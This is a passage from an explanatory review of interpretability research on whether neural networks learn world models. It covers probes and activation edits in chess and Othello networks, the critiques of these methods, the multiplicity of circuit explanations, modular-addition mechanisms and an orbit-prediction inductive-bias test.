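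That increase alone does not show that the network was using an edited board. If the edit had only stopped it from moving a pawn on c2, most of its moves would still have been legal, because most moves by other pieces are legal with or without that pawn. Better evidence is that 85.4 per cent of the network's moves after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent must have been legal only because the piece was gone. For example, a queen might have moved onto the square the pawn had left. The edit was imprecise, though, and in one example deleting a pawn also made the probe less certain about the others.

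Karvonen also tried editing a single layer of the smaller network. Without an edit, 41 per cent of the network's moves were legal on the changed board.

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the changed board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the middle of the network worked well. Editing the last layer had almost no effect, and editing the first layer made the moves much worse.

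The networks had also learned to estimate how good the players were. A linear probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. To see whether the network used this estimate, Karvonen took its average activations in 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average in 2,000 games between weak ones. Subtracting this "skill vector" from the activations cut the 16-layer network's score against the weakest level of Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent. Adding it raised the score only to 72.3 per cent.

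Adding the skill vector helped much more when games began with 20 random moves. These openings had lowered the network's score to 16.7 per cent, and the vector raised it to 43.2 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the random moves led the network to represent the players as weak and predict more weak moves. Consistent with this, the probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill.

The mistake resembles the forecaster's mistake with the barometer. A bad opening usually indicates a weak player, but not when a random number generator chose the moves, and the network's input does not show how they were chosen.

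### What a probe can get wrong

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two ways a probe could mislead researchers about an Othello network. The network might store only a record of the moves, while the probe learns the rules and computes the board from that record. Or the activations might contain the board without the network using it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for the first problem. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language network called ELMo. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define a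 probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe could memorize arbitrary labels almost as well as it could identify real parts of speech. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

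Selectivity can also change which layer seems to contain the information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognize.

Other researchers have criticized the control task. The word *love* can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task may be fairly trivial and look nothing like natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored as the least selective on the control task, but another test suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still used, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents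 them as a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

A newer version would suit board games. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the correct labels among states at the same point in a sequence. A probe that relies only on how far the sequence has gone should do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. In chess, this would show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the move number. That share can be large in the opening, when most pieces are still on their starting squares.

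For Othello, the first problem is less serious with linear probes, because a weighted sum of the moves generally can't determine which discs have changed colour. The second problem occurs in practice. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers. Even a one-layer network made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from its activations. But when they changed the activations to represent a different board, the one-layer networks did not switch to the moves for that board.

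The depth of the edit mattered in the eight-layer network, as it did in Karvonen's. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to a single layer worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no apparent effect on the next move, although a linear probe could correctly read the state of 99.5 per cent of the squares there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network's representation of the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network computes the next move mostly from the information there.

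### Comparing networks instead of probing them

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid the weaknesses of probes by comparing networks. They trained models from seven families (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) to play Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Errors rose to between 3 and 6 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language did not reliably help and often made the results worse.

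Yuan and Søgaard then took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games and searched for a linear transformation from one set to the other. After the transformation, the similarity scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, depending on the pair of models, the training games and the method. They regard this as more direct evidence of a world model than the earlier probes.

The result suggests that different designs learn something similar, but it does not show that they learn the board. The models were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games made illegal moves between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so they may have shared an incomplete or mistaken representation. Two models could also match because both stored the same moves, or because their final layers were already close to producing similar predictions. The similarity scores involve no activation edits,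 so they cannot show whether a model uses what it shares with the others. The study is better evidence that the Othello results do not depend on one architecture than that any of these models has the right causal structure.

### Complete and partial use

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define two degrees to which a network can use a world model. The use is complete if the world model determines the network's whole output. If g is the probe's reading of the board, this means that some function u satisfies

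output = u(g(activations))

If g gives only the board and whose turn it is, two games that reach the same position must then produce exactly the same probabilities for every move. Partial use requires this only for some aspect of the output, such as which moves are legal:

aspect of output = u(g(activations))

The aspect must vary, since otherwise any world model would meet the definition. Both equations need to hold only approximately, so a network can meet the definition while also relying on rules of thumb unrelated to the world model.

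The Othello edits are good evidence of partial use. Changing the board inside the network usually changes the set of leading moves in the right way, but the edits do not test whether the board determines each move's exact probability. In Karvonen's chess networks, the board cannot determine the whole output, because changing their estimate of the players' skill also changes the moves. A world model that contained both the board and skill might come closer to complete use.

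### Are the probed board and the moves independent?

Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board their probes read had no causal role in most of their 24 chess networks. They did not edit the activations. One of their three pieces of evidence was that misleading the probe was a weak way to force an illegal move.

Balogh and Jelasity first compared two gradients at the last layer, where each network has 768 activations. One gradient gives the direction in which to change the activations to improve the next-move prediction, and the other gives the direction that would improve the probe's reading of the board. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity over 10,000 games was between 0 and 0.034 for every network. They concluded that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

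But in a space this large, nearly any two directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, above or below zero. Over 10,000 random pairs, the positive and negative values would almost cancel out, so the small positive averages in 21 of the 24 networks probably reflect some real overlap. Even so, a low average is weak evidence that the two tasks are separate in the network.

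The gradients could also cancel out in a network that relied heavily on the board. Suppose a position has two equally common moves, and the network correctly gives each a probability of 50 per cent. When a player chooses the first move, the gradient points towards raising its probability, which is exactly opposite to the gradient when a player chooses the second. The probe's gradient is the same both times because the board is the same. Its cosines with the two opposite gradients therefore average to zero, whether or not the network used the board to find the moves.

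This cancellation affects the half of the networks trained to predict the next token. The other half learned to give every legal move equal probability, so their gradients do not depend on which move a player chose. But either kind of gradient shows how to correct the remaining errors, and little about the information used to make the predictions that are already right.

The other evidence comes from illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity had White mislead the probe as much as possible, and when a network replied with an illegal move, they checked whether that move would have been legal on the board that the probe read. If the network had been following a misread board, the move should usually have been legal on that board. In the networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 2 to 19 per cent of the illegal moves were. (The study's text describes this ratio the other way round, but only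 the table's caption fits the argument.)

This is stronger evidence than the gradients, and it shows that misreadings by the probe explain few of these errors. The network may still have used the board, because a correct board combined with a wrong rule for blocked pieces would produce the same result. The evidence also covers only the positions where the network failed, and it might have used the board correctly everywhere else.

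Training the probe together with the network gave a similar result. For the network trained on 10 million random games by next-token prediction, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The 95.5 per cent figure overstates how well the separately trained probe read the pieces, because it was right about only 88 per cent of the squares that held a piece or that it predicted held one. About 99.9 per cent of the network's moves were legal whether the probe was trained jointly or separately, so making the board easier to read at the last layer did not help the network play.

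A readable board after the last layer might not help the network, because all that remains is to turn the activations into a score for each token, and each score is essentially a weighted sum. Legality in chess often depends on combinations of pieces. A rook on a1 cannot move if its own side has pieces on a2 and b1, while a knight on a1 cannot move if its own side has pieces on b3 and c2. No weighted sum of the contents of individual squares gives the right answer in every case, for the same reason that a linear probe could not turn "mine" and "yours" into black and white. A network that uses the board to find legal moves must do much of that calculation before the last layer, so a board that is readable at the end may just be left over from it.

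The results of Karvonen and of Hazineh and colleagues fit this explanation. In both studies, editing the network's representation of the board at the last layer had little or no effect, but editing it in the middle layers worked well. If Balogh and Jelasity had studied only the last layer of those networks, they might have concluded that the board did not matter in those networks either.

The results therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Balogh and Jelasity provide reasonable evidence that the board at the last layer contributes little to the next move. Both Karvonen and Nanda et al. show that changing the board across several layers can change the moves. These findings are compatible, but the second contradicts any general claim that boards found by probes are irrelevant to prediction.

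There could still be a real difference between the chess networks. Karvonen used notation that usually names the moving piece, as in Nf3, while Balogh and Jelasity used only the starting and ending squares, as in g1f3. The networks could have learned to track the board differently, even though both studies used games from Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity's probes also labelled pieces as black or white, so they might have missed a representation based on whose turn it was. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, with both kinds of label, would test directly whether those networks use an internal representation of the board.

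## Reverse-engineering the computation: one behaviour, several mechanisms

A probe can find a representation of the board in an Othello network, and editing activations can show that the network's moves depend on it. Neither method shows how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or a legal move from the board. Any wrong rule would be in one of those two steps, so some researchers trace them through individual neurons.

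### The rules inside an Othello network

In 2024, researchers analysed an eight-layer Othello network trained on random games. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer shifts the network's internal representation of the board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. This is correct when the disc on A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. A neuron in the first layer suppresses the second-layer neuron unless someone has already played B4.

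The rule is approximate because it checks that the squares are occupied but not whose discs are on them. It therefore also takes effect in some positions where the move at A4 flipped no discs. Later layers usually correct the mistake. When a probe was used to track single squares through the layers, its readings often switched back and forth before settling. The rule is also specific to one place on the board, so the same pattern of discs one row down needs a different neuron.

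Choosing a legal move works in a similar way. A move is legal if a straight run of the opponent's discs lies between it and one of the player's own discs, and there are 1,036 such patterns. The researchers found 610 neurons that each respond almost exactly when the board contains one of a small group of patterns that make the same move legal. Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average and barely affected other moves. Switching off such neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the move by 15 per cent, so they seem to suppress it. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

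The network has too few layers to update the board move by move. It also can't easily start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is finished only in the later layers and information never flows back to earlier ones. Adding up many quick estimates lets it compute the current board without needing the finished previous one.

The researchers called the result a bag of heuristics, meaning a collection of separate rules of thumb. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

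### A world model or a substitute for one?

This is arguably a substitute because the real rule of Othello is the same everywhere on the board, while the network seems to have learned separate rules for different parts of it. The rule for row 4 need not agree with the rule for row 5, and the network may have no reliable neuron for a pattern that is very rare in the training games. Such gaps might explain the original Othello network's rare illegal moves, although nobody has traced them to missing rules.

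However, a list of local rules can be systematic as a whole. An ordinary Othello program would look much like such a list to someone who could see only the processor, which checks one square and one direction at a time. If the processor did all these checks at once, as a network does, an observer might see a mass of unrelated rules and miss the program. The patterns also have a short description, since combining each square with each of the eight directions and each possible length of run gives exactly 1,036. Of these, 76 belong to the four central squares, where nobody can play because they are full from the start.

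However, that short description is of the game, and the network benefits from it only if learning the pattern in one place helps it in another. One could test this by leaving out of the training set every game in which one particular pattern made a move legal. A network with a shared rule should still handle the missing pattern, while a network that learned each pattern separately should fail on it. The earlier experiment without games that opened with C5 does not settle this, because the remaining games contained the same patterns.

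Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model does not depend on how the network computes the board, so a board assembled from heuristics can still meet it. It is reasonable to call the Othello network's board a world model and still expect its rules to be patchy.

### Arithmetic without carrying

Language models seem to do simple arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They looked for the circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a computation. To find it, they replaced one component's activations with its activations on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the circuit alone accounted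 for 96 per cent of the full model's performance.

In the second half of that model, about 200 neurons per layer did most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of them to simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, for example, and others respond when the first number is even. None of them computes 158 on its own. Some raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, others pass information on to later layers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total score. If one group of neurons raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises those of answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases. A third pattern could then raise one of these above the other two.

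Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and reduced accuracy less on other problems. The effect was partial because several types of neuron support each answer. Switching off the neurons that matched a particular problem in several ways at once cut accuracy much further.

The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics on average than the problems it got right, but the heuristics' combined support for the right answer was a little weaker. The comparison used only 100 problems and the differences were small, so it is weak evidence about why the model makes mistakes.

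Nikankin and colleagues point out that a large enough set of heuristics could be exactly right for Othello's 64-square board, but that no such set is likely to cover all numbers. They also admit that they chose the types of pattern by eye and counted a neuron as a match when the overlap exceeded 60 per cent. The smaller Llama 3 model reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that column subtraction works on. A model that reads digits separately, or writes out its working, might use a different method.

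### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is a small enough task to reverse-engineer with formulas. The numbers wrap round as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sums modulo 59 and found two methods that produce perfect scores. Both first place the numbers round a circle. On a 12-hour circle each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

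| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place 10 and 3 on the circle | (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) | (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) |
| Combine the points | Add the angles: (0.87, 0.50) | Take the midpoint: (0.25, 0.07) |
| Angle of the result | 30° | 15° |
| Read off the answer | 30° is 1 | Double the angle: 30° is 1 |

The clock method has to multiply coordinates, because

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

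and the formula for the sine is similar. The attention mechanism, which lets a transformer combine information from different places in its input, can do this multiplication.

The pizza method takes its name from the slices into which it divides the circle. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on a single line through the centre, at 15 degrees on one side and 195 on the other. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees. A network can double the angle approximately without multiplying anything. If the midpoint is (x, y), it computes

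|x| − |y|  and  (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 10 + 3, these come to 0.18 and 0.09, which give a point at about 27 degrees. The nearest number on the dial is 1. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this calculation.

Unlike the clock method, the pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks get round this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

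Zhong and colleagues tested the explanation by deleting circles. A pizza network with one circle left was right on 32.8 per cent of sums, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as expected from the pizza method. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while a clock network with the same number was still right every time. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's outputs. The clock formula explained 75 per cent, so a wrong account of a mechanism can fit the outputs quite well.

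The method a network learned depended on its design. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock, and those whose attention treated every input alike tended to learn the pizza. Many networks learned neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on held-out sums arranged the numbers in circles, and nobody has fully explained how the others work.

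### Are the clock and the pizza the same?

Two later papers argue that the methods have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number is 10. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on one circle, and the overlap between these sets gives a single answer. The sets are only approximate, so the method works even for a prime modulus such as 59. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed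 that pattern.

This still allows real differences in how a network computes each set. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock circuit does not occur naturally. They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and studied each group as a whole, including in networks released by Zhong and colleagues. Even in the clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints would. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

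A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of mixing them first, uses four dimensions. The points in these networks form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface, because the network keeps both numbers' positions on the circle. Adding the two positions flattens the torus into the disc of midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore treat all the networks as one family.

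The dispute is partly about how much detail an explanation should include. Both networks use the circles and combine them in the same way. But after the researchers removed all but three circles, one network still got every sum right and the other got nearly 9 per cent wrong. That difference matters to someone who plans to shrink or edit the networks, but not to someone who only wants to know how they represent numbers.

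### Skipping the steps

A network can also reach the right state without following the steps that lead to it in the world. Suppose a light is off at first, and each press of a switch toggles it. A program can always give the light's correct state by updating its record after each press, or by counting all the presses and checking whether the total is even.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) generalizes this example to finite-state machines, the kind of world that Vafa and colleagues used to define their tests. It proves that a transformer with few layers can often replace a long series of state changes with a single pass. For some of these machines, the number of layers needed does not grow with the length of the sequence. In experiments, ordinary training found such solutions.

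A "shortcut" here is a computation that saves steps, and it can be exactly correct. Researchers should therefore not expect to find a network applying the rules of its world one event at a time. A shortcut may also fail on different inputs than a step-by-step program would. A program that flips its record at every press works for any number of presses, but a network that counts the presses needs to handle large totals, and training on short sequences may not have taught it to.

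### Same picture, different parts

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made a broader argument in 2025 using networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a point's coordinates and outputs its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and his colleagues used conventional training to make new networks draw the same images. The new pictures closely matched the originals, but the networks' internal structure differed. Changing a single parameter in the skull network from Picbreeder could open the mouth and leave the rest recognizable as a skull. In the conventionally trained version, changing a single parameter tended to distort the picture in ways that had little to do with the skull's parts.

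They call the second kind of representation fractured because the network stores what should be one fact in several disconnected places, and entangled because it mixes facts that should be separate. A fractured network may draw both sides of a symmetrical face correctly without representing the symmetry, much as an Othello network may treat each row of the board separately. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it harms creativity and further learning.

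This has been demonstrated in small models but is still a hypothesis about large ones. The comparison also changes more than the training method, because the Picbreeder networks came from a long search through many different images, while the new networks had a single image to copy. But it does show that a network can get every point of a picture right even when its parts correspond poorly to the parts of what it draws.

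### Matching a network to an algorithm

Claims about mechanisms need a stricter test than resemblance, and the usual one is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that the two still correspond after we change a variable and make the matching change to the activations.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, stores their sum in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. To check, she runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and records that group's activations. Then she runs it on 1 + 2 + 3, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones. If she is right, the network should add 3 to 9 and output 12. This is an interchange test. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the proposed algorithm predicts.

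In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether a perfect score singles out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. Of all the possible circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. On average, each could be read as a series of logic gates in 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings.

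Starting from the algorithm did not identify a single mechanism. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and many other formulas give the same results. Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms and found that both achieved perfect interchange accuracy. Together, the two could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

The median number of circuit readings grew quickly with network size, from 38 with hidden layers of two neurons to 910,000 with layers of five, and every network had more than one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

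Some of this ambiguity comes from requiring each neuron to be read as a logic gate. A neuron might output 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. It computes "or" if a researcher counts anything above 0.3 as true, and "and" if the cut-off is 0.7. Both readings are rough descriptions of a neuron that counts its true inputs. This explains why each circuit has so many readings, but not why so many different circuits work.

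The results get worse if researchers put no limit on the map's complexity. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. If a network's activations are different for every input, the map can recover the input from them and run the algorithm itself. Researchers would then attribute to the network a result that the map computed.

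Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice with untrained language models, whose parameters were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With a flexible enough map, the models scored 100 per cent on the interchange test for an algorithm that solves the task. Powerful probes pose the same danger, but here the map also passes a causal test.

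### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search repeatedly and see whether they find the same one each time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They studied a copying task in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They searched for circuits by removing connections that had little effect on the output. Running the search on common words, rare words and words in between, three times each, gave 75 circuits.

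The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between common and rare words also worked. Many researchers would take the different connections as a sign of different mechanisms, but Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has several routes for the same information and that the search keeps some of them more or less by chance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests told the rules apart.

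They also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. If researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected, accuracy can look up to 85 percentage points higher.

The results look less reassuring in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which kept the data much the same and changed the settings of the search. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the Mary and John task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work. Just under half of the combinations produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers carried out the computation and how widely it was spread. The statements disagreed for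 73 per cent of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

Much of the disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and looked only at which layers produced the behaviour, 27 per cent of pairs disagreed, against 38 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore agree more often than chance, but someone who reads a single paper could easily get the wrong idea of where in the network the computation happens.

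Mahale also argues that these circuits are not interchangeable, because pairs of circuits agreed on which sentences they got right barely more often than chance would predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits hardly perform the task. A third of them had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits at the least accurate sizes averaged 51 per cent accuracy, about what guessing between two names would give. Comparing such circuits reveals little about whether two good circuits work in the same way. At the most accurate sizes, circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time. Low agreement there means that their few errors fell on different sentences, which could happen even if they shared a mechanism.

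*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used questions that need two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question into the full question. For 28 of 32 questions across three models, the model then ranked the first-step answer ("France") above the final answer ("Paris"). Copying random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Fewer than 12 neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. In such cases, it would be misleading to say that "these 12 neurons" hold the fact.

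Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying information about the question. In a quiz about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other questions in the quiz changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question was. The model depended on this constant signal, though there was no sign that it carried information about any particular city.

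### Narrowing the choice

One response is that explanations need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motions in different terms. Physicists use whichever is convenient. Similarly, an explanation of a network may be good enough if it correctly predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it. This is a fair answer when the rival explanations make the same predictions about anything people plan to do with the network. But it doesn't help someone who wants to remove a behaviour that one explanation places in the early layers and the other in the late ones.

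Another approach is to require more than one kind of evidence. Yavuz's capital-city neurons passed the zeroing test but failed the replacement test, so using both would have prevented a mistake. Méloux and colleagues recommend that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more component. Mahale suggests that researchers who report a circuit also report how many of the other reasonable settings lead to the same conclusion.

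Researchers often allow only linear maps, which cannot run most algorithms by themselves, and this would block the trick that worked on untrained models. But any restriction assumes something about how networks store information, so a map that is too simple can miss a real mechanism. In Othello, a linear probe for black and white missed a board that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" could recover almost perfectly. Since a map that is too flexible can make a network appear to have a mechanism it lacks, running the same map on an untrained network at least shows how much of the score comes from the map.

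The most convincing explanations predict observations beyond those used to find them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a growing demand for reproducible, falsifiable claims about mechanisms. The pizza method meets this demand well because it implied that a network with one circle would fail on numbers at nearly opposite points, and the network did. The bag of heuristics should be testable in the same way. If an Othello network has no reliable neuron for some pattern, its illegal moves and missed legal ones should cluster in positions that depend on that pattern.

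## Testing how a model adapts to new tasks: the planetary orbit dispute

Researchers can also test a network's world model without looking inside the network. They give it a new task with very few examples and see how it handles cases the examples don't settle. Its answers in those cases depend on tendencies it already had before it saw the examples.

The best-known test of how a model adapts to new tasks uses planetary orbits. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet travels along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on cannonballs and tides. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa says that both accounts predicted orbits equally well, but that Newton's ideas also worked for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model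 Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has also learned the force that explains them. They concluded that it has not, but two papers from 2026 dispute why it failed, or whether it failed at all.

### Learning from a few examples

When a network learns a new task, its inductive bias is its preference for some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average over all the rules that could have produced the data, so every method suits some kinds of world better than others. A world model narrows the choice of rules by requiring that an answer depend only on the state. A network that has learned a particular world model should therefore prefer rules that are consistent with it.

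Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, though unlike other probes it does not read activations. They choose a world model to test for and give each of its states a random label, 0 or 1. They then fine-tune (further train) a copy of the network on a small set of labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. The score for respecting state measures how consistently the network gives the same label to two sequences that end in the same state. The score for distinguishing state measures how well it avoids treating different states as one. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

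Vafa compares one of the test worlds to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. Take four sequences of calls:

- "Stay" ends on pad 1.
- "Right, left" ends on pad 1.
- "Right" ends on pad 2.
- "Right, right, left" ends on pad 2.

Different learners would score as follows.

| What the learner's label depends on | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
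|---|---|---|
| The frog's pad | 1 | 1 |
| The exact sequence of calls | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing (every sequence gets the same label) | 1 | 0 |
| The last call only | 0 | 0.75 |

The learner that uses only the last call never connects two sequences that end on the same pad, so their labels agree only by chance. Of the four pairs that end on different pads, it wrongly merges one: "right, left" and "right, right, left".

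### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

For the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the position of each body at intervals of a week or six months, which gave 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

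They then fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small tasks. In each task the answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues used the force on each planet in our solar system. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, gave the network the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit, and had it predict the rest. Correct predictions would point at the Sun and weaken with distance from it, but many of the network's predictions pointed elsewhere.

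Finally, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They gave its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When given the oracle's predictions instead, it found Newton's law every time.

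### What the strange formulas show

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples, which they call galaxies, were each 1,000 points drawn at random from a single test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so one function produced the predictions in all five samples. If that function had followed a simple law, the program would probably have found it repeatedly, as it did for the oracle. It found five unrelated formulas instead, which suggests that the network's predictions followed no simple law. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is about 0.54 for every planet in the data, so it describes a nearly constant force.

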